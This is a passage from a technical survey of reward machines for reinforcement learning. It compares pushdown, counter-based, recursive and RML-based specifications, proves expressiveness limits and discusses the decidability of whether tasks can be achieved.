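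The proof, adapted from Guha and colleagues, is by contradiction. Suppose a pushdown reward machine could give both rewards. We copy all its states and, in the copy, let the event C do what B does in the original. We then change the machine so that it jumps to the copy at the first reward and accepts at the second. The new machine would accept exactly the traces $A^N B^N C^N$, which is impossible because this language is not context-free.

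Adding one event makes both tasks deterministic. The event can mark the midpoint of the palindrome or, in the payment task, declare which payment the agent is aiming for before it first visits A. The excluded tasks are not hard to judge either, since a program can easily compare a trace with its reversal after every event, and general parsing algorithms exist for all context-free languages. But such a program's memory is no longer a single stack, so the product process has a different and usually larger set of configurations.

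Giving rewards on time requires a little less than determinism. Guha and colleagues study history-deterministic automata, which may have several possible moves as long as the right one depends only on the past and the next event. In a delivery task based on one of their examples, the agent collects $i$ parcels at A, visits B, collects $j$ more at A, and visits B again. It may then make as many deliveries at C as there are parcels in the larger load, before a last visit to B. The automaton stores both loads on the stack and either keeps or discards the second one at the second visit to B. A separate program that compares $i$ with $j$ could make this choice immediately.

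The stack machine cannot make the comparison itself without destroying the counts. Guha and colleagues prove this through the complement. If a deterministic machine recognised the task, another could recognise the traces that break the limit. That second machine would have to check the deliveries against both loads, which is impossible with one stack. Their class lies strictly between the deterministic and the general context-free languages. A designer can check whether an automaton is deterministic by reading its transition table, but no algorithm can decide whether a given automaton belongs to their class.

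Determinism also has benefits. Löding lists what is known about the decision problems:

| Question about stack automata | Deterministic | Nondeterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Do two automata accept the same language? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Is the language regular? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Does one language contain the other? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For machines that give a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise, a program can check whether two machines reward the same traces. It can also check whether a simple reward machine would be enough. The second check relies on history equivalence. If the language is regular, every configuration above a stack height that depends on the automaton's size is equivalent to a lower one. Redirecting transitions to these lower configurations leaves a finite automaton. But no program can always tell whether a version of a task meant to be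 stricter rewards only traces that the original also rewards.

### One counter is weaker than one stack

In the matching-visits task, only the number of stored symbols matters, not their order. A one-counter automaton is enough for such tasks. It has finitely many states and a counter $c \geq 0$. Each transition depends on the state, the event and whether $c$ is zero, and it can change $c$ by a constant.

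Varricchione and colleagues show how to turn any one-counter reward automaton into a pushdown reward machine. The stack alphabet is $\{\#, \square\}$. The symbol # stays at the bottom, and the number of squares above it is the value of the counter, so the counter is zero exactly when # is on top. To add $m$, the machine pushes $m$ squares in one transition. Subtracting takes longer because a transition can pop only one symbol:

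1. On reading the event, the machine moves to the first of $m$ helper states and leaves the stack alone.
2. From each helper state, a silent transition pops one square and leads to the next helper state. If # is already on top, it stays there, because the counter cannot become negative.
3. The last silent transition leads to the state in which the original automaton would have ended up.

Each set of helper states belongs to one combination of old state, event and top symbol, so the machine's next state is always determined.

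In the matching-visits task, the machine has to pay at the last visit to C, but it tests for zero before it subtracts. The counter should therefore hold $N - 1$ instead of $N$. The first A only changes the state from $v_0$ to $v_1$, and each further A adds a square. B leads to $v_2$, where each C removes a square if there is one and otherwise completes the task. With $h$ as the helper state, the trace AABCC gives this run:

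| Event | State after | Stack after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | $v_0$ | # | |
| A | $v_1$ | # | 0 |
| A | $v_1$ | □ # | 0 |
| B | $v_2$ | □ # | 0 |
| C | $h$ | □ # | 0 |
| (silent) | $v_2$ | # | 0 |
| C | $f$ | # | 1 |

The environment does not change during the silent move, so the agent takes five event-producing steps while the machine makes six moves. When each C subtracts only 1, the helper state is convenient but not necessary, because the machine could pop the square while reading C. The machine needs the helper state if each C must cancel two visits to A.

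The published construction misplaces some rewards. When a transition lowers the counter, the construction puts the reward on the last silent move. But the product process takes its reward from $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'), z)$, which covers only the transition that reads the event. If the original automaton gave a reward of 0.1 for each delivery that lowered the counter, the agent would never receive it. Putting the reward on the transition that reads the event, and giving the silent moves a reward of 0, fixes this.

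The translation does not work in the other direction, since one counter cannot replace a stack. Varricchione and colleagues cite a 1966 theorem for this, and counting configurations shows why it is true. If a one-counter automaton has ten states and changes its counter by at most 1 per event, the counter is between 0 and 3 after three events, so the automaton has at most $10 \times 4 = 40$ possible configurations. The grammar of the treasure task allows $4^3 = 64$ different sequences of three outward moves, and each requires a different return path. At least two of these sequences must therefore lead to the same configuration, after which the automaton treats any given return path the same way.

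Adding states only postpones the failure. If an automaton has $q$ states and changes its counter by at most $c$ per event, it has at most $q(cm+1)$ configurations after $m$ events, which grows much more slowly than $4^m$. Silent moves do not change this, because an automaton that can only test its counter for zero cannot stop a long run of silent increases. It repeats a state during the run and then keeps increasing the counter for ever. Two counters are enough to store a path as a number, but this takes more time and a larger policy, as later sections examine.

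### Recursive decision processes

The stack can also be part of the environment. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses recursive Markov decision processes, which consist of finitely many component MDPs that can call one another like procedures in a program. A component has ordinary nodes, entry nodes where a call begins and exit nodes where it ends. It may also contain boxes, each of which stands for a call to a component, possibly the one containing the box.

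The state of the whole process is a pair $(\kappa, q)$, where $\kappa$ is the stack of boxes whose calls have not yet ended and $q$ is the current position. There are three cases:

- At an ordinary position, the agent chooses an action and the process moves at random, as in any MDP.
- At the entrance to a box $b$, the process pushes $b$ onto $\kappa$ and continues at the matching entry node of the component that $b$ calls.
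- At an exit node, the process pops the top box and continues at the matching exit of that box. If the stack is empty, the run ends.

Hierarchies of reward machines also use calls but forbid circular ones. In these processes, a component may call itself, so the stack can grow without limit. Hahn and colleagues note that the processes are as expressive as MDPs with an unbounded stack.

As an example of a task beyond ordinary reward machines, Hahn and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that must reach a target without draining its battery. Each unit of time at a charging station adds one unit of charge, and each move uses one. They represent charging as a call and discharging as a return, so the height of the stack is the battery level.

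They do not spell out the components, but one is enough. Suppose the agent starts at the charging station in the nine-cell grid with an empty battery, and C is the target. The component has an entry and an exit for each of the nine cells. To charge, the agent calls the component again at the same cell. To move, it leaves the current component through the exit for the new cell, and the caller continues from there. If the agent moves when no call is open, the run ends without a reward. Once the agent reaches the target, it leaves the component through a tenth exit, then leaves each caller through the same exit, which ends the run.

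Getting from the start to C takes three moves. If an agent charges three times and then moves down, down and right, the level goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 and the agent reaches C. If it charges only twice, the level is 0 when it gets to the bottom row, and its next move ends the run. The nine exits for the cells are necessary because the exit is the only information kept when a call returns. With a single exit, the agent's position would be lost. The number of exits also affects what an algorithm can decide or learn, since the more favourable results of Hahn and colleagues are for components with one exit.

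A pushdown reward machine for the same task is simpler. It pushes a square when the agent charges and pops one when the agent moves. The agent fails if it moves with # on top of the stack, and gets the reward when it reaches the target. Since all the squares are identical, a single counter could replace the stack, so the battery task is a weaker case for a stack than the treasure task. If the battery had a capacity of $K$ units, as a real one would, the task would be regular, because there would be only $K+1$ charge levels to track.

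### What connects the two formalisms

Hahn and colleagues state that recursive processes can capture any context-free requirement on a finite MDP, but they do not prove it. Varricchione and colleagues note that the argument is missing and leave a formal connection to future work. No proof seems to have been published by December 2026.

For deterministic tasks, a translation is easy to sketch. Each stack symbol gets a component with an entry and an exit for every pair of environment state and machine state. Pushing a symbol becomes a call, and popping it becomes a return. These calls and returns add steps, which must not be discounted. Hahn and colleagues sum rewards without a discount and assume that every policy ends the run in finite expected time. To meet this assumption, one can replace a discount factor $\gamma$ with a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the run stops at each step of the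 environment.

Translating a recursive process back into a pushdown reward machine is harder, because the process's stack can affect what happens to the agent. For instance, an empty battery could leave the agent stranded in its cell. A pushdown reward machine can only change the reward or end the episode, and does not change the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$.

For context-free tasks in general, the claim depends on who resolves the nondeterminism. In one experiment, Hahn and colleagues ask an agent on a 3 × 3 grid to reach the centre by a sequence of actions that forms a palindrome of even length. Nothing in the task marks the midpoint, so they give the agent an extra action to announce it, which turns the requirement into a marked palindrome.

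This works if the agent controls the whole sequence, but it can fail when events are random. Suppose the environment produces the event 0 twice and then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to stop or to produce two more. Both 00 and 0000 are palindromes of even length, so every run satisfies the requirement. But the midpoint comes after the first 0 in 00 and after the second in 0000, and the agent has to choose between them before the coin toss. It therefore collects the reward in only half of the runs. The recursive process then measures how well the agent guesses rather than how often the requirement holds.

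*Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) reverses these roles, so the policy keeps the stack and the system it controls chooses nondeterministically among the grammar rules. Together they can realise every context-free language. The result concerns which strings they can accept but does not provide a rule for rewarding an agent during the episode.

No extensions of pushdown reward machines have appeared yet. Krug and Neider cite them in 2026, but their own symbolic machines have no stack. Donnelly and colleagues get extra memory from a specification language in which events can carry data such as numbers and strings, and software builds the machine from the specification. Pushdown reward machines still lack such a language. Varricchione and colleagues suggest LR grammars, which are used for programming languages, because standard methods already turn them into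 deterministic automata with a stack.

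## Tasks that need counters or a full computer

A machine with one stack cannot check that three counts are equal, but a machine with two counters can. If the two-counter machine can also make any number of silent transitions between events, it can carry out any computation, including ones that never end and so never produce a reward.

### The counting reward automaton

The automaton that Bester and colleagues propose has working states $U$, a starting state $u_0$, final states $F$ and $k$ counters $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$. Each counter holds a whole number that starts at 0 and cannot go below it. Transitions depend on the counters only through the zero test $Z(c)$, a list of $k$ bits in which the $i$th bit is 0 if $c_i = 0$ and 1 otherwise. There are again two functions:

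$$\delta(u,\sigma,Z(c)) = (u', m), \qquad \lambda(u,\sigma,Z(c)) = r.$$

When the event $\sigma$ occurs, the machine goes to state $u'$, adds the integers $m = (m_1, \dots, m_k)$ to its counters and outputs the reward $r$. The designer fixes $m$ for each transition, so a transition can add 7 or subtract 2, but it cannot double a counter or copy one counter into another. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which the counters stay at 0.

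If $\sigma$ is the empty string, the transition is silent. Bester and colleagues do not say what happens when a silent transition and one that reads an event are both available. The rule for pushdown reward machines resolves this if the zero test replaces the top stack symbol.

Their machine for matching visits, $A^N B C^N$, has one counter and two working states. In $u_0$, every A adds 1, and B leads to $u_1$. In $u_1$, every C subtracts 1. Once the counter is zero in $u_1$, the next transition ends the task and pays 1, whatever the event. The trace AABCC gives this run:

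| Event | State after | Counter after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | $u_0$ | 0 | |
| A | $u_0$ | 1 | 0 |
| A | $u_0$ | 2 | 0 |
| B | $u_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| C | $u_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| C | $u_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| any step | $f$ | 0 | 1 |

In this version, a step with no relevant event also counts as an input, so the machine moves at every step of the environment. The reward arrives one step after the last C, so it is discounted by an extra factor of $\gamma$. Storing $N-1$ instead of $N$, as the pushdown machine for this task did, removes the delay.

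### Mail and coffee

In the office errand with mail and coffee, the agent fails if it breaks a decoration or gets a count wrong. The successful traces are $M^N K^N P^N$, where M is an item of mail, K is a coffee and P is a delivery.

Bester and colleagues use two counters and three working states, one each for collecting, making coffee and delivering. In one way to program the counters, the first holds the number of coffees still to make, so M adds 1 to it and K subtracts 1. The second holds one less than the number of coffees made so far, so every K after the first adds 1 to it. The machine accepts P only when the first counter is zero. Each P then subtracts 1 from the second counter, unless that counter is already zero, in which case P completes the errand. Any other event is a failure.

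| Event | State after | Counters after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | collecting | 0, 0 | |
| M | collecting | 1, 0 | 0 |
| M | collecting | 2, 0 | 0 |
| K | making coffee | 1, 0 | 0 |
| K | making coffee | 0, 1 | 0 |
| P | delivering | 0, 0 | 0 |
| P | $f$ | 0, 0 | 1 |

No machine with a single stack, deterministic or not, can do this. The proof uses the pumping lemma. For every context-free language, there is a length $p$ such that any string in the language with at least $p$ symbols can be cut into five pieces $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$, where $x_2x_3x_4$ has at most $p$ symbols, $x_2$ and $x_4$ are not both empty, and $x_1x_2^i x_3 x_4^i x_5$ is in the language for every $i$. In $M^pK^pP^p$, the piece $x_2x_3x_4$ is too short to contain both an M and a P. Repeating $x_2$ and $x_4$ therefore adds events but leaves the number of Ms or the number of Ps unchanged, so the three counts are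 no longer equal.

The errand needs more than a stack because the machine has to use the same number twice. Bester and colleagues give a different reason, that the agent must remember both the amount of mail and the number of coffees. But a stack can handle two numbers if the machine uses the more recent one first, as in the traces $A^i B^j C^j D^i$.

Counters are also easy to combine. The three-counts task is the intersection of "as many Bs as As" and "as many Cs as Bs", both with the letters in alphabetical order. Each of these needs one counter. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (Merrill, 2020) proves that tasks for counter machines without silent transitions are closed under intersection, union and complement, because one can run the machines in parallel and combine their answers. Running two stack machines in parallel would take two stacks, but a pushdown reward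 machine has only one. Counters can also handle chores that come in any order. *Reversible Computations of One-Way Counter Automata* (2022) describes a machine that accepts any mixture of As, Bs and Cs with equal totals, using one counter to compare As with Bs and another to compare As with Cs.

Capping the amount of mail makes the errand regular, but the finite machine grows faster with the cap than it does for matching visits. For at most $K$ items, histories fall into $3 + 2K + K(K-1)/2$ equivalence classes, which is 12 for $K = 3$ (the cap in one of the training experiments), 68 for $K = 10$ and 5,153 for $K = 100$. The counting automaton has three working states in every case.

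### The limit without silent transitions

The machines for both tasks make one transition per event, which computer scientists call operating in real time. The training algorithm that Bester and colleagues published does the same, updating the machine exactly once per environment step. In a later master's thesis, Bester (2024) presents this synchronous operation as an advantage of counters over stacks and tapes. However, the limit of one transition per step greatly restricts the tasks that the machine can reward.

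The argument that one counter cannot replace a stack extends to any fixed number of counters. If an automaton has $q$ states and $k$ counters and changes each counter by at most $c$ per event, then after $n$ events it has at most

$$q\,(cn+1)^k$$

possible configurations. For a given automaton, this is a polynomial in $n$. Marked palindromes of zeros and ones, however, have $2^n$ possible first halves of length $n$, and each needs its own configuration. With ten states, two counters and $c = 1$, it has at most 1,440 configurations after 11 events, but there are 2,048 first halves to keep apart. Five counters would postpone the failure to 28 events at most. A fixed number of silent transitions per event would not help either, because it only increases $c$.

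Varricchione and colleagues take this argument from Fischer, Meyer and Rosenberg's *Counter Machines and Counter Languages* (1968). The same argument also rules out the treasure task. Real-time counters therefore do not fit into the ladder of memory. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) says that their languages cut across the Chomsky hierarchy. Real-time counter machines can check three equal counts but not marked palindromes, while the reverse is true of machines with a stack.

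Merrill gives another example of the limits of counting. Suppose an agent writes a logical formula with the operators in front, such as "or 0 1" for "0 or 1". One counter can check that the formula is complete by tracking how many values are still missing. Each "and" or "or" raises this number by 1, and each 0 or 1 lowers it by 1. But no real-time counter machine can check whether the formula is true. There are $2^p$ possible sequences of $p$ operators, and each makes the truth of the formula depend differently on the values that follow.

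### Two counters as a computer

Allowing unlimited silent transitions removes the restriction, because a counter can then store an entire stack as one number. For the treasure task, the counter can store the path as a base-5 number with the digits u = 1, d = 2, l = 3 and r = 4. The digit 0 never occurs, so the counter is zero exactly when the stack is empty. Pushing the digit $g$ changes the number $n$ to $5n + g$, so the path ddr gives 2, 12 and then 64. Popping divides $n$ by 5, which gives the top symbol as the remainder and the rest of the stack as the quotient.

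Since no single transition can multiply or divide, the machine needs the second counter as a workspace:

- To push $g$, it repeatedly subtracts 1 from the counter that holds $n$ and adds 5 to the other one. When the first counter reaches zero, it adds $g$ to the other.
- To pop, it subtracts 1 at a time and adds 1 to the other counter after every fifth subtraction. Its state records how many subtractions it has made since then, and this is the remainder when the first counter reaches zero.

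The counters swap roles after each operation, and the state keeps track of which counter has which role. Pushing r onto dd takes 12 rounds of subtraction, and popping it takes 64. After ten moves, the number is between 2,441,406 and 9,765,624, and the next push takes that many rounds. Varricchione and colleagues used a similar base-4 code for their counting automaton and found that the number of operations per step grew exponentially with the length of the path.

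A Turing machine's tape can be split into two stacks, one for the cells to the left of its reading head and one for the rest. Moving the head one cell to the right pops a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes it onto the left-hand one. Simulating both stacks takes three counters, one for each stack and one as workspace. Two counters are enough if one of them stores the values of all three, $x$, $y$ and $z$, as the single number $2^x 3^y 5^z$. Adding 1 to $y$ multiplies this number by 3, subtracting 1 divides it by 3, and $y$ is zero exactly when the number is not divisible by 3. The second counter is workspace for these operations.

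Bester and colleagues base the generality of their automata on this classic result, but it has little practical use. If one of the stacks holds the path ddr, the combined number is at least $2^{64}$. Counting through it once takes about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ silent transitions, or 585 years at a billion per second.

Silent transitions also invalidate a bound that Bester and colleagues place on counter values in episodes of at most $H$ steps, which is $H$ times the largest increment in $\delta$. In the machine for the treasure task, the largest increment is 5, so the bound after three moves is 15, but the path ddr brings a counter to 64. The bound is correct only if silent transitions never raise a counter.

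In the thesis, Bester uses the same bound to prove that a reward machine can replace any counting reward automaton when episodes have a maximum length. The conclusion still holds if every sequence of silent transitions ends, because finitely many traces lead to finitely many configurations. But the reward machine may need far more states than the proof allows.

### Recursively enumerable or decidable?

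The paper says that the automata cover the recursively enumerable languages. Bester's thesis claims only the decidable languages, but it calls this class "type 0", which is the Chomsky hierarchy's name for the recursively enumerable languages. Whether "recursively enumerable" or "decidable" is correct depends on when the agent is to receive the reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for each step has to be available before the next step. Suppose an automaton always finishes its silent transitions and, after each event, outputs a reward of 1 exactly when the trace so far is in $T$. Then $T$ is decidable, because one can test any trace by running the automaton on it and checking the last reward.

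Conversely, suppose that some program decides $T$. Two counters can simulate the program between events, but the product process takes its reward from the transition that reads the event, so the automaton must compute the possible rewards in advance. After the trace $w$, it decides for each event $\sigma$ in the finite alphabet whether $w\sigma$ is in $T$, and stores the answers in its state. The correct reward is then ready when the next event arrives. Counting reward automata with step-by-step rewards therefore cover exactly the decidable tasks, as claimed in the thesis.

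This excludes the halting-program task. If an automaton runs the program when the agent steps onto C, and the program never halts, the silent transitions never end, so the reward for that step is undefined.

"Recursively enumerable" is correct if the agent should receive a single reward when the machine accepts, however late that is. In the halting-program task, the automaton can simulate one step of the program per step of the environment and output a reward of 0 until the program halts, while the agent waits on C. The reward is now defined at every step, because each simulated program step takes only finitely many silent transitions. The same method works for every recursively enumerable task. It works for no others, because anyone can confirm a successful trace by running the automaton until it outputs a nonzero reward.

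Discounting changes what the agent optimises, because late rewards are worth less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for a program that halts after 100 steps is worth about 0.00003 when the agent steps onto C. If episodes have a maximum length, the agent is rewarded only for programs that halt in time, which makes the task decidable.

Neither class describes the published training algorithm, which makes one machine transition per environment step and so can't deliver even the treasure task's reward on time.

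### Reward machines from a monitoring language

Designers might prefer to write a specification and let software handle the memory. The reward machines of Donnelly and colleagues use the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which was built for checking a running system's events against a specification.

An event in RML might record that the agent moved, that the direction was north and that the distance was 3. The pattern move($x$, $y$) matches this event and stores "north" as $x$ and 3 as $y$, so the specification can go on to require a move south over the same distance. Other operators express sequence, choice, repetition, interleaving and conditions. Named definitions can have a numerical parameter and refer to themselves. Donnelly and colleagues give a specification for $A^N B^N$, which is easy to adapt to matching visits:

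$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Main} &= \mathcal{A}\langle 1\rangle \\
\mathcal{A}\langle n\rangle &= A\ \big(\mathcal{A}\langle n+1\rangle \ \text{ or }\ B\ \mathcal{C}\langle n-1\rangle\big) \\
\mathcal{C}\langle n\rangle &= \text{if } n > 0 \text{ then } C\ \mathcal{C}\langle n-1\rangle \text{ else } C
\end{aligned}$$

The monitor's configuration is the part of the specification that remains to be satisfied, and each event rewrites it:

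| Event | What remains |
|---|---|
| (start) | $\mathcal{A}\langle 1\rangle$ |
| A | $\mathcal{A}\langle 2\rangle$ or $B\ \mathcal{C}\langle 0\rangle$ |
| A | $\mathcal{A}\langle 3\rangle$ or $B\ \mathcal{C}\langle 1\rangle$ |
| B | $\mathcal{C}\langle 1\rangle$ |
| C | $\mathcal{C}\langle 0\rangle$ |
| C | nothing |

After each event, the monitor returns one of four verdicts. "True" and "false" mean that no later events can change the result, while "currently true" and "currently false" mean that later events could still change it. The designer assigns a reward to each verdict and can add a bonus whenever the remaining specification changes. The agent's policy depends on the environment state and the remaining specification.

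The bonus can make it more rewarding for an agent to leave a counting task unfinished. In matching visits, every further visit to A changes the specification and so earns the bonus, and the agent can make one every two steps. With a bonus of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, doing this forever gives a discounted return of about 500, so a reward of 100 for completing the task would be too small to make stopping worthwhile.

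Donnelly and colleagues show that these machines are strictly more expressive than ordinary reward machines. RML includes all the operators of regular expressions, so it covers every regular task, and it also covers $A^N B^N$, which is not regular. They leave open which class of languages RML corresponds to, what is decidable about it and how it compares with counting reward automata. If definitions can have several parameters, it seems that RML can reproduce any counting reward automaton that has no silent transitions, using one definition per machine state and one parameter per counter. If so, no program can always distinguish "false" from "currently false", because it would have to determine whether a two-counter machine can still reach success.

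Donnelly and colleagues ran two training experiments, both with tabular Q-learning on a grid of letters. In one, cell A displays a number $N$ between 1 and 10, and the agent must visit A, B and C once each and then D $N$ times. The RML agent learned the task for every $N$. Two agents with a counting reward automaton learned it only up to $N = 3$, because Donnelly and colleagues gave the automaton no events for larger numbers. Seven more transitions, each adding a different number to the counter, would have covered the rest. But RML needs no upper limit on $N$, whereas a counting reward automaton needs one because its alphabet is finite.

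For $N \leq 3$, the RML agent learned faster than ordinary Q-learning with the counting automaton and more slowly than the version with counterfactual updates. This is weak evidence about the machines themselves, because the rewards also differed. The RML agent received 100 for success and 10 for each change in the specification, whereas the others received 1 for each step of progress.

The other experiment fixed $N$ at 1 and tested whether the agent needs to see the monitor's configuration. Agents that saw it learned to succeed every time within 1,000 episodes, with or without the bonus for progress. An agent trained with RMLGym, an earlier framework that passes on only the rewards, did not learn the task reliably, as expected with a non-Markovian reward.

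Donnelly and colleagues also compare the lengths of the specifications. In their example, the agent visits A $N$ times and then B, after which it must go to C if $N < M$ and to D if $N \geq M$, for some fixed $M$. RML can compare $N$ with $M$ directly. Donnelly and colleagues argue that a counting reward automaton needs about $M$ states or counters, because it can test a counter only for zero.

A countdown avoids this. On the first A, the automaton adds $M - 1$ to its counter in a single transition, and each further A subtracts 1 unless the counter is already zero. When the agent reaches B, the counter is zero exactly when $N \geq M$. For $M = 3$, the counter is 1 after two visits, so the agent should go to C, and 0 after three or more, so the agent should go to D. One counter and three working states are enough for any $M$.

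## Whether a task can be achieved at all

A designer who has a machine for a task and knows the environment's transition probabilities may want to know, before training an agent, whether any policy can complete the task. We assume that the environment is finite, the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so a policy's expected return is its probability of success. The best probability $v^*$ is the supremum of this probability over all policies, the smallest number that no policy exceeds.

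The designer could ask whether $v^*$ is above 0, whether the agent can succeed with probability one (or as close to one as desired), and whether $v^*$ exceeds some threshold. Suppose the agent in the grid breaks down with probability 0.1 on every move. The task "A then B" takes at least three moves, so $v^* = 0.9^3 = 0.729$. Success is possible but not certain, and $v^*$ exceeds a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.75. If each move instead fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the agent where it was, the agent can keep trying and succeeds with probability one.

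### Success with positive probability

Whether $v^* > 0$ depends on which steps are possible and not on how likely they are. Let $R$ be the set of traces that the environment can produce. Then $v^* > 0$ if and only if $T \cap R$ is not empty:

- If $T \cap R$ contains a trace, some finite run produces it. A policy that chooses the actions of this run completes it with a probability that is a product of finitely many positive numbers.
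- If some policy succeeds with positive probability, at least one successful run has positive probability, because there are only countably many finite runs. The trace of that run is in $T \cap R$.

The set $R$ is regular, because the environment can serve as a nondeterministic finite automaton. Each possible step is a transition labelled with its event, and every state accepts. The designer is therefore asking whether a task language and a regular language have a string in common.

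For a regular task, a program can search the graph of pairs $(s,u)$ for a path to success. For "A then B" in the grid, this graph has only 18 pairs.

For a context-free task, the intersection $T \cap R$ is also context-free. Running the stack machine alongside the environment gives another stack machine, whose states are the pairs $q = (s,u)$. It has infinitely many configurations, so a program cannot search them all. Instead, it collects triples $(q,z,q')$. Such a triple means that the machine can start in $q$ with $z$ on top of the stack and reach $q'$ at the moment when $z$ is gone, without touching anything below it. If each transition replaces the top symbol with at most two symbols, which helper states can ensure, two rules are enough:

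1. If a transition pops $z$ and leads from $q$ to $q'$, add $(q,z,q')$.
2. If a transition replaces $z$ with one or two new symbols, add $(q,z,q')$ if known triples remove the new symbols in turn and end in $q'$.

In the treasure task, call the centre cell M and the cell below it N. The program finds the route through them from its far end:

- In C, the agent takes the treasure and moves left, which removes an r and leaves it in N on the way back.
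- In N on the way out, the agent can move right, get rid of the new r as above, and then move up. This removes a d and leaves it in M on the way back.
- In M on the way out, the agent can move down, get rid of the new d as above, and then move up. This removes another d and leaves it at the start.
- From the start, the agent can move down, get rid of the d as above, and leave the grid with only $Z$ on the stack.

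With 18 pairs and five stack symbols, there are at most $18 \times 5 \times 18 = 1{,}620$ triples. In general, the number of triples and the running time are both polynomial. The procedure does not require the machine to be deterministic, so it also works for unmarked palindromes. It also covers one-counter tasks, since a counter is a stack with a single kind of token.

No procedure can decide in general whether a task can be achieved if it requires two stack machines to accept the same trace. The reason is the Post correspondence problem, as stated in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024). Given pairs of words $(v_1,w_1), \dots, (v_k,w_k)$, the problem is to decide whether there is a non-empty sequence of indices for which the $v$ words and the $w$ words, each joined in that order, spell the same string. For the pairs (a, ab) and (ba,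 a), the sequence 1, 2 works because both sides spell aba. No program can solve the problem in general, even for five pairs.

An agent can propose a solution by writing the string and then the indices in reverse, here aba21. One machine pushes the letters and pops $v_i$ at each index $i$, and the other does the same with $w_i$. Both accept exactly when the proposal is correct, so the combined task is achievable if and only if the word pairs have a solution. No program can decide whether two deterministic context-free languages overlap, and *Visibly Pushdown Modular Games* (2014) also uses this fact to show that certain games on recursive graphs are undecidable.

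An environment with a single state is enough to make context-sensitive tasks undecidable. Let the only action be to wait, which produces the event A. For any program $M$ that takes no input, define the task

$$T_M = \{A^n : M \text{ halts within } n \text{ steps}\}.$$

This language is context-sensitive, since a Turing machine visits at most $n+1$ cells of its tape in $n$ steps. The agent can complete the task by waiting long enough if $M$ halts, and cannot complete it otherwise. Deciding whether the task is achievable would therefore solve the halting problem, even though it is easy to check whether a single trace completes the task.

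This environment is deterministic, so $v^*$ is either 0 or 1, and the questions about probability one and thresholds are undecidable too. If $M$ is a program for a two-counter machine, a counting reward automaton can execute one instruction of $M$ per event, so the result holds even without silent transitions.

For recursively enumerable tasks, it is also undecidable whether $v^* > 0$, since they include the context-sensitive ones. If $v^* > 0$, a program can still confirm this by trying more and more runs and giving the machine more and more time on each.

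### Planning for regular tasks

The product process of a regular task is finite, so standard planning methods answer the remaining questions. Let $x(s,u)$ be the best probability of success from the pair $(s,u)$. It is 1 after success and 0 after failure, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$x(s,u) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s',u'), \qquad u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big).$$

The correct values are the smallest non-negative solution. Other solutions can exist because waiting in place gives the equation $x = x$, which any number satisfies. Linear programming finds the smallest solution in polynomial time, along with an optimal policy that depends only on the current pair. *Approximating the Termination Value of One-Counter MDPs and Stochastic Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) builds on this standard fact. Since an optimal policy exists, an agent that can succeed with probability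 arbitrarily close to one can also succeed with probability one.

The program can decide whether $v^* = 1$ without arithmetic. It deletes all pairs from which no path leads to success, then deletes every action that might lead to a deleted pair, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Success with probability one is possible if the starting pair remains. In the grid with breakdowns, the program first deletes the broken-down state. Every move might lead there, so it then deletes every move, and no starting pair remains. If moves can fail but never cause a breakdown, the starting pair remains.

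These running times assume that the designer supplies a machine. Piribauer and Baier (2024) note in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time when the specification is instead given in linear temporal logic.

### One counter

With a counter, the product process is infinite and an optimal policy may not exist. *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2009) studies whether the counter reaches 0 in processes with finitely many states and a counter that changes by at most 1 per step. This model fits tasks in which an empty counter ends the episode, such as matching visits, if the counter starts at 1 and runs down to 0 after success or failure.

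The easier case is when the agent may end in any state. Suppose an agent owes one delivery. Each attempt clears one delivery with probability $p$ and otherwise brings in a new order. After a failed attempt the agent owes two deliveries and has to clear them one after the other, so the probability $x$ of clearing a debt of one satisfies

$$x = p + (1-p)x^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and $p/(1-p)$, and the smaller one is correct. The agent clears its debt with probability 1 if $p \geq \tfrac12$, but with probability $2/3$ if $p = 0.4$. Brázdil and colleagues prove that, for all such processes, a program can decide in polynomial time whether $v^* = 1$, and that if so, some policy achieves this value.

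This changes when only certain end states count as success. Suppose each visit to A gives the agent one coin flip, and it can't collect more once it starts flipping. It succeeds if any flip lands heads. An agent that collects $n$ flips succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is 0.5 for one flip and about 0.999 for ten. So $v^* = 1$, but no policy succeeds with probability one, because the agent must stop collecting before it can flip, and any finite number of flips may all land tails. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with the same structure. Capping the number of visits at $K$ makes the task regular, and collecting $K$ flips is then optimal.

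For chosen end states, Brázdil and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm that decides whether some policy succeeds with probability exactly one. For each counter value, it marks the states from which this is possible. A run that starts at counter value $i+1$ must pass through $i$ and arrive there in a marked state, so the marks at $i$ determine the marks at $i+1$. With $|Q|$ states there are up to $2^{|Q|}$ patterns of marks (262,144 for a product with 18 states), so the patterns eventually repeat. The algorithm tries every possible repeating pattern and period and checks which marks it can justify.

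A much faster algorithm is unlikely because the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Brázdil and colleagues prove this with alternating automata that read words of a single repeated letter. In some states, such an automaton accepts if at least one successor accepts, and in the others it accepts only if all successors do. An agent chooses the word's length by raising the counter, which then counts down as the automaton reads. The agent picks the successor in the first group of states, and chance picks it in the second. The agent succeeds with probability one only if every random branch accepts, so it can do this exactly when the automaton accepts some word.

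According to Piribauer and Baier, it was still an open problem in 2024 whether an agent can finish in chosen end states with probability arbitrarily close to one.

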